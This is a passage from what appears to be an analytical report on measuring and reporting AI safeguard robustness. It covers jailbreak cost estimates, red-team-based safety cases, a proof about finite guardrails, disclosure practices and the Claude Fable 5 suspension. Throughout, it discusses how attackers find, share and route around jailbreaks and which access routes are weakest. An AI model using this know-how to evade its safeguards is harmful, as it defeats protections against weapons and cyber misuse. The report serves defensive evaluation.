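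The tester spent $30,000 to establish that figure. A random search that finds nothing always supports a floor of about one third of what the search cost. A tester who spends ten times as much and also finds nothing will report a floor ten times as high for the same model. The floor also doubles if the model's price doubles. Readers therefore need to know the number of trials as well as the dollar figure.

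An attacker can succeed for less than the expected cost of $10,000. If 0.3% of the pool works, someone with $3,000 can afford 100 trials and has about a 26% chance of finding a working attack. If ten such people search separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, and that person can share the attack with the rest.

Grading errors weaken the bound further. If the grader misses a quarter of the real successes, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 0.4% and the floor falls to $7,500.

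The calculation also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. A pool of single messages, for example, can't bound the success rate of an attacker who continues the conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco tested both kinds of attack on 15 closed models. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for longer conversations. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so an evaluator can't estimate the success rate for longer conversations by adding a fixed amount to the single-message rate.

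Even for attacks in the pool, the bound applies only to attackers who choose at random. FAR.AI's red-teamer did far better than the random search while using the same building blocks.

Finding no jailbreak in a test doesn't show that none exists. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Sol helped with cyberattacks when a universal jailbreak was used. Both results can be true, because a sample of 1,500 attacks can easily miss a rare attack and can't include new ones.

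### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

Timm and colleagues converted the leaderboard's results into dollars in two ways. The simpler method divides FAR.AI's spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For random search, they report $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 63 and 18 jailbreaks respectively, that implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000.

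An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the report's Appendix B estimates the cost of finding one and then stopping. This attacker takes candidate attacks in random order and screens each on 8 requests, as FAR.AI did. Survivors go on to a full test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first universal jailbreak. The expected cost is a product of four numbers:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

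The short first test saves most of the money. If 10% of candidates pass it, testing a candidate takes an average of 17.5 attempts instead of 103.

The redundancy factor corrects for successful attacks that resemble one another. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number they contain between them, leaving out blocks common to every candidate. Suppose ten attacks work equally well. If they have nothing in common, the factor is 1 and the cost doesn't change. If each pair has an overlap of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and if all ten are identical, it is 10. These are the resulting costs for the two weaker models:

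| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in all five domains.

The correction is based on the idea that ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. That is true for an attacker who deliberately explores different kinds of attack, but not for the attacker in the appendix, who draws candidates at random. If 10 candidates in 1,000 work, that attacker needs roughly 100 draws on average to find one, whether or not the ten are alike. The correction therefore probably overestimates how many draws random search needs. It is more useful for predicting repairs, since one patch may stop all the attacks that rely on the same trick.

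The choice of method can reverse the order of the domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24. In the table, cyber is the most expensive to break of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok. A developer deciding where to start repairs would get opposite answers from the two methods.

The $14,200 floor needs even more caution. It comes from the rule of three, and the formula uses each model's own price, yet the report gives the same figure for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak. It also gives that figure both for an attacker who starts with the short test of 8 requests and for one who runs the full test on every candidate. By the formula, the first attacker should pay less than a tenth as much as the second if hardly any candidates pass the short test. Grok's result in biology raises the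 same doubt, because FAR.AI spent only about $3,700 on the random search against Grok across all domains, and a third of that is about $1,200.

The floor therefore seems to describe an attacker who tests every candidate in full. For that attacker, the report puts the cost of breaking Grok at $719 to $954 in the four domains where it broke, and the cost of breaking Gemini at $1,900 to $6,200. The floor is about 15 times Grok's highest figure and a little over twice Gemini's. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares the floor with the $58 average, which FAR.AI calculated differently. The real gap may still be that large or larger, because the floor is only a minimum. The ranking of the models is better supported, since it stayed the same at every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

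These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they include payments for using the model but not the attacker's time, so they are not market prices. An attacker could pay much more if they are a novice without the toolkit, or much less if they are an expert who skips the random search.

### Switching to another company's model

FAR.AI also applies the lowest-cost rule across companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who is refused will probably try several models until they give up, get caught or find a weak one. The safety of the whole field would then depend heavily on the weakest models that attackers can reach. If an attacker can get the help they need from Grok for $58, raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $100,000 won't stop them.

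Switching to a weaker model helps an attacker only if that model is good enough for the job. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond what existing models or tools already provide. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score zero, because anyone can buy that service on the black market. When only the strongest models can do the job, strong safeguards on the best model still protect people.

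Evidence about real attackers is mixed. Axios reported that hackers of all skill levels in the Talos logs worked mostly with closed models, even though attackers can remove any filters on open-weight models. They may have wanted the better models, or met too few refusals to bother switching. But Talos collected logs from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so most of the logs would involve closed models even if many other attackers had switched to open-weight ones.

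A developer can't use a rival's weakness to defend its own claim. The claim in the example is about how much help an attacker can get from this service, and an easy jailbreak of a rival's service doesn't change that. The rival's weakness matters when a government asks how much this service adds to the existing danger.

### A safety case built from separate tests

A minimum cost doesn't show how many attacks the safeguards would prevent. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, try to estimate this number for a hypothetical developer by combining the results of separate tests. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this approach as one option among several.

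The hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. It considers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The estimate proceeds in six steps:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer plots the number answered against the hours spent, with partial credit for answers less helpful than an unprotected model's.
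3. The developer adds the time lost to bans to the red team's hours.
4. The developer combines the red team's curves into one estimate of the time, *E*(*r*), that an attacker loses to safeguards while getting *r* requests answered.
5. Specialists estimate how many people try each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it.
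6. The developer delays the unprotected version's success curve by *E*(*r*). An attacker who would have reached a certain chance of success after 30 days now reaches it after 30 days plus the time lost to safeguards.

The last step assumes that safeguards prevent misuse by requiring so much effort that some attackers give up before they would have succeeded.

This example uses invented figures. Suppose 100 people try each year, and safeguards make everything take three times as long. The table shows each group's chance of succeeding before its members give up.

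| Gives up after | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 270 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Someone who persists for 90 days against the protected assistant gets as far as they would have got in 30 days with the unprotected one, so their chance is 1%. Over the year, the unprotected assistant adds 2.75 successes to the 0.35 that would have happened anyway, and the protected one adds 0.45. Multiplying by the damage per success gives the added harm, which the developer compares with its limit. (Anyone who rebuilds the model should know that the printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the unprotected assistant's curve, evidently by mistake.)

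The developer also has to keep the estimate valid after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working, with money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

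### Where the safety case could fail

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The model assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant. Real attackers would adapt. They might ask only the questions that save them the most time and look up the rest elsewhere, which would make the safeguards less of an obstacle than the model predicts. Some would stop using the assistant altogether. Because the model leaves this out, the delayed curve can fall below the curve for people with no assistant if evading the safeguards takes long enough, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant prevents attacks. At each point, the developer should use the higher of the two probabilities.

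Clymer and colleagues also assume that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of answers a day, three in their example. In the red-team test, the developer repairs a discovered jailbreak after three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. In the real service, repairs happen only every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues consider this difference harmless because a novice couldn't use more than three answers in a day. But a novice with a working jailbreak could collect 60 answers in an afternoon and use them over the next 20 days. A red-teamer would lose the same jailbreak after three answers, so the test would overstate the protection.

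In the model, attempts are independent and their number stays the same from year to year. Both assumptions become doubtful once people share a jailbreak. If one in five red-teamers breaks the service in 10 hours and the others need 50, averaging their times is reasonable as long as real attackers work alone, since a person can't choose to be more skilled. Once the fastest one publishes the method, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it. In the table's example, the expected number of successes would rise back towards 3.1, and could exceed that if the publicity attracted more attackers.

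The three months in the simulation start when the jailbreak appears, but the month allowed for repairs starts when the developer notices the problem, so the developer has two months to notice it. If a small group used the jailbreak privately for ten weeks, the developer would act too late. The calculation doesn't work for harms that take days instead of months, such as some cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

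The argument needs to cover each access route. One of its claims is that the safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in the real service, apart from the ones tested separately. The hypothetical developer has one interface, so it has to defend this claim only once. The developer in the running example would have to defend it for the app, the interface, the reseller and the laboratory assistant, and use the *E*(*r*) of the easiest route. If it used the chat app's curve for all four, the final figure could be far too low even if every other step were correct.

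Finally, most of the supporting evidence for the model is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the requests are representative, how many people will try, and whether the assumptions are cautious enough. The result is proportional to the number of attempts, so if experts think that number could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the protected assistant in the example adds between 0.045 and 4.5 successes a year, however precisely the red team measured its hours. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

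The estimate is more reliable for comparisons. A developer who doubles *E*(*r*) can see which attackers would give up. The uncertain number of attempts cancels out when the developer compares one safeguard's proportional reduction with another's. Writing the argument as a set of claims also lets a critic challenge each claim separately, as with the saved answers above.

### A proof about finite guardrails

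*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Apostol Vassilev, 2026) argues that it is impossible to prove that a set of safeguards stops every attack. If so, evaluators cannot use such a proof to avoid these estimates. NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, summarised his conclusion in his own words: there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It assumes a policy that forbids certain prompts, and a checker that confirms a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify. At first, prompts can be of any length. The argument then runs as follows:

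1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Some forbidden prompts therefore need a longer program to print them.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this for some forbidden prompt. A simple program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it.
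4. That program can be much shorter than *n* bits, because writing down even a number like one million takes only 20 bits. It would have printed a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

There are thus true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never confirm. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but that requires a further argument, which the proof doesn't include. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the program needed to print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that blocked every message, for example, would stop every harmful prompt, even though it couldn't prove the statement either.

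*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states a related limit in a way that avoids this problem. It shows that no guardrail algorithm that decides whether a program may run can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and no others. A guardrail that blocks everything, for example, also blocks programs without that behaviour. The paper also shows that a finite list of forbidden programs always misses some dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many.

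Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of his theorem for this case. In one of its two branches, the statement that the checker fails to confirm is false, so failing to confirm it is not a weakness. Vassilev is more convincing when he makes the practical point that current models accept such long prompts that nobody could test every possible one.

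Even if a prompt that evades the safeguards always exists, the proof doesn't show how many such prompts there are, how long it takes to find one or how useful the answer would be. Vassilev points out that it gives attackers no method for finding one. The proof is therefore compatible with the claim in the example, which limits the attacker to 100 hours and $5,000 and allows usable answers to 5% of requests. It also covers only attacks made through prompts, so it doesn't apply to stolen accounts.

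Because of these limits, Vassilev recommends making it harder for attackers to find prompts that work. A new rule can stop prompts that got past the old rules, even though other prompts will still get through. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he wants red teams to search constantly for new attacks, developers to update their guardrails after each discovery, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He aims to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

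Years of successful jailbreaks are reason enough to doubt that any filter is perfect, so that goal doesn't depend on his proof. Reaching it depends on how many people share the cost of finding a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find. If it works for a month and the finder sells it to 200 people, the finder can recover the cost by charging each of them $70. If the developer repairs the weakness within a day, when only five people have bought the jailbreak, the finder has to charge each of them $2,800. The developer can therefore make a jailbreak more expensive for each buyer by repairing the weakness sooner, even if the weakness is no harder to find.

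## Reporting results and repeating the tests after changes

Most people who rely on a safeguard test see only the page or two that the developer publishes about it. They can't rerun the attacks, so those pages have to tell them how far the result applies to the service they use. For the developer in the example, a sufficient entry on the programmers' interface could look like this (the details are invented):

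| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Routes | Tested: programmers' interface. Omitted: chat app, reseller, laboratory assistant, vetted biologists' programme |
| Configuration and date | Current model, refusal training, input and output filters, default settings, 1–19 September |
| Attackers | Five people with biology degrees, each with 100 hours and $5,000, who could see which layer had blocked them |
| Result | 8 of 200 requests answered (4%); the true rate could be about 7% |
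| Grader | Software; specialists checked all 8 successes and 100 supposed failures, and found no errors |
| Legitimate use | 2.5% of biologists' requests blocked, above the limit of 2% |
| Failures and repairs | Uploaded files bypassed the input filter; repaired on 12 September, rechecked with markers only |
| Decision | Claim unresolved; the developer will loosen the input filter and repeat the test |

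The other lines show that the service hasn't yet met its 5% limit. If a developer published only the 4%, the figure would be accurate, but most readers would conclude that the service had met the limit.

Readers often can't work out such limits for themselves. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard of safety scores for 18 models and asked 21 people to explore it. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small and the participants rated their own understanding, but printing the omitted routes next to the score takes the developer almost no effort.

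The dashboard also gives a reason to publish the worst result as well as the average. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each test item in several ways and placed it in a simulated deployment. When they counted only the lowest score for each item, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is automatic, because the lowest of several scores can't be above their average, and people who checked a sample of the changes found that 17% no longer tested the original harm. The lowest score is still useful because an attacker can also reword requests and will keep whichever version works.

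### Undisclosed and untested

If a published result omits the reseller, nobody may have tested that route, or the developer may have tested it and kept the result private. An outsider has no evidence about the reseller in either case, but a regulator can ask to see a private result this week, whereas a missing test may take a month to run.

Developers could prevent the confusion by labelling every route in the inventory "result published", "result withheld" or "not tested". They could use the same labels for safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, would write "result withheld" for the number of configuration faults that UK AISI found. A developer that has never measured how quickly banned users return should write "not tested" next to its account bans.

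### GovAI's proposed standard

The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. The first two are meant to improve comparability across companies, the third addresses the deployment environment, the fourth and fifth address safeguards that change over time, and the last two are meant to preserve legitimate science.

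1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on benign prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model.
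4. Specify how safeguard requirements get stricter as a model gives more biological uplift within one capability tier.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add compensating oversight where such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

The third recommendation would change published results the most. The example's inventory has five routes, so the developer would have to publish up to five judgements. Each judgement would have to go beyond a score, because the same 4% could be adequate for a weak model at the reseller and inadequate for the current model in the app. However, a developer that decides which configurations are "major" by traffic could leave out a little-used reseller, which may be the route an attacker would choose.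 It would be safer to count a configuration as major if it gives access to a capable model, however few people use it.

GovAI doesn't regard the seven recommendations as enough to judge whether safeguards are adequate, so it also outlines a preliminary framework of questions for evaluators. The questions cover every part of the safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after release. The answers could be combined into "safeguard levels" that indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different threat actors. A customer could use a level more easily than twenty figures, but if the level were an average, strong filters would hide weak account checks.

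Some of the tools needed for this already exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a benchmark that checks whether models refuse hazardous biology requests and still answer safe ones. This benchmark could serve the first recommendation. For capability tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, a reporting standard that initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with advice from 23 experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM as a checklist to compare three developers' model reports. A version of STREAM for safeguards would need extra items on routes, attackers and repairs.

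### Two releases from September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The table lists disclosures from these cards and the companies' accompanying pages that are relevant to GovAI's points.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | Separate exploit results for standard settings and vetted defenders; gaps in the action monitor's coverage | Results with and without the app's system prompt; flagged requests go to an older model on most interfaces |
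| Tests without all safeguards | Main jailbreak tests use the model alone | Tests in seven languages omit real-time probes and monitoring |
| Outside attackers | Four private firms, which could see the stage that blocked them | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours |
| What they found | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with a weaker model's help |
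| Legitimate use | 95.3% of benign requests allowed in SecureBio's biology test | A warning that filters will block some benign uses |
| Repairs or changes | Countermeasures against jailbreaks from automated searches | Source-code vulnerability searches now allowed for all users |

Both companies report on more than one configuration, which meets GovAI's third recommendation. But readers can't use the table to rank the two services, because OpenAI's testers looked for jailbreaks above a severity bar that OpenAI had set, while Trajectory Labs tried to obtain working exploits. Following the first two recommendations would allow a comparison, because the tests would share requests and a severity bar.

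OpenAI also claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. This suggests progress but doesn't show that Astra is robust enough, because it is also more capable. Anthropic calls the cyber capabilities of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the strongest of any models it has released, so safeguards that were adequate for an earlier model may not be adequate for these. This is the reason for GovAI's fourth recommendation.

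The two companies differ in how they link results to decisions. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a plan to give advanced cyber access only to a group of testers at first, and to vetted defenders later. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that, based on its capability assessments, it used the same chemical and biological protections for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Claude Opus 5. To judge how well those protections work on Sonnet 5.5, a reader has to find the Opus 5 results and check whether they cover the same routes and settings.

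Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate those risks. The accompanying Code of Practice prioritises four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Emmerson and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify which technical evaluations count as meaningful evidence. So when a provider states that it has carried out adversarial testing under Article 55, a customer who uses the model through a reseller can't tell whether anyone attacked the reseller's version.

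### Secrecy and outside evaluators

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A list of the biology questions that a model answered, a working prompt, or details of an unrepaired fault could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore proposes three tiers of sharing. Companies may also want to protect commercial information.

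These reasons apply to only some of the lines in the example entry. The prompts and the unrepaired fault should stay private, but the dates, the testers' hours and the grader's error rate are of little use to attackers. The list of untested routes is a harder case, because it could show an attacker where to start. The developer could publish the number of untested routes and tell a regulator or outside evaluator which ones they are.

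An outside evaluator can also confirm that the withheld parts don't change the conclusion. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations. In its account of how it applies the standard, SecureBio describes five areas:

- **Access.** It asks for a version close to the one that users will get and another without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. It reports which configurations it received and whether its access was sufficient.
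- **Conflicts of interest.** It discloses funding and accepts none that depends on the results.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
- **Transparency.** It reports the evaluations, tools, settings and results.
- **Sensitive information.** Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. It states whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions.

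SecureBio also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on these, the developer may have trained on material from the test.

An evaluator can follow every AEF-1 rule and still have seen only one configuration before release, so the developer also has to disclose what it did not give the evaluator.

### When outsiders find a jailbreak

A developer may say it knows of no universal jailbreak partly because people who found one had no way to report it. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the MATS research programme and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, argue that outsiders often can't report jailbreaks. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered concrete ways to do so. For jailbreaks related to weapons, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality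 agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even weaknesses the company had already fixed.

Google relied on feedback buttons inside its products, arguing that repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and point out that the buttons give users no way to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automatic reply.

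Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though a serious finding would embarrass the developer. Both write partly from their own dealings with developers, and outsiders can't check how typical those were, but anyone can read the restrictions in the bounty programmes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication could help attackers. Their proposed agreements would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers under these agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want published grading criteria and, later, an independent clearing house modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

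Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close to this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers about it, though Anthropic pays nothing.

### When a result expires

A safeguard test result describes one configuration during one period. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score taken with Fable 5's filters a moving target because Anthropic can retune them at any time. A result can also become outdated without any change to the service if someone publishes a better attack.

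Repeating a full test after every small change would take too long, and waiting a year would leave some changes untested for months. A developer could divide the work like this:

| Change | Quick checks | Full adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All checks, every route | Before release |
| Retrained filter or new threshold | Old jailbreaks, legitimate requests, markers | Before release if the change loosens or replaces the filter |
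| New tool or file type | Markers in everything the tool returns | Before release, on routes with the tool |
| New reseller or outside product | Markers, comparison of settings | Before launch, unless a tested route has the same configuration and user controls |
| New published attack | The attack itself, every route | If the attack works, even partly |
| None known | Markers every day | Every six months |

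The six-month interval is a judgement call, and a service with more dangerous capabilities may need a shorter one. The quick checks should run automatically and block the change if they fail. They can show that an update broke something, but they include no adaptive attacks.

The developer should send the same set of legitimate requests before and after the change. Suppose a filter blocks 4 of 200 requests before an update and 9 afterwards. If the two sets were different, the increase could easily be due to chance. The developer who reuses the same set may find that five requests are newly blocked and none newly allowed. If the update were equally likely to change a request's outcome in either direction, all five changes would be from allowed to blocked only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

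### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later it shut both down because of a US government order.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call on 11 June. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop providing both models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

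Accounts of the deadline differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The Decoder links the 90 minutes to the written order, sent at about 5:20 p.m.

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than a jailbreak. According to Freifeld, who reported on a copy of the letter for Reuters, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.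 According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic considers this a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. But a later Anthropic post about its filters lists exploit development among the uses they are meant to block, so the government had some reason to see the demonstration as a failure.

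Government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch and did not find a universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding doesn't contradict that result, because safeguards can have a narrow jailbreak without having a universal one.

After the order, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic names, including Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because on other code it might have exposed flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

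Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, wrote on LinkedIn that Amazon had used a technique that defenders use, not a jailbreak. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests. Any attack success rate or false-positive rate measured at launch was therefore out of date within three weeks.

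On 26 June, Lutnick let a limited group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreaking concerns. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after what he called an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Cyber Security News (2026), his letter cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on releases, and to disclose malicious activity.

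The new filter deals with Amazon's technique but does much less about the risk described in Lutnick's first letter. A foreign intelligence service could still use permitted answers, another technique or someone else's account.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The scores give a level from 0 to 4, which graders may raise but not lower. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding added no capability and would be rated level 0, but someone who expected the technique to work on harder code would score it higher.

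The scale also makes severity depend on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects that flaw.

A shared scale would have given the two sides a specific question to test, but it wouldn't have settled who decides or what level justifies a shutdown. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticises officials for improvising and relying on informal conversations, and warns that this would be more dangerous with a biological capability, which is harder to measure. The developer in the example could add the missing rule to the decision line of its report by stating which finding after release would make it suspend a route, who would confirm the finding, and how soon.
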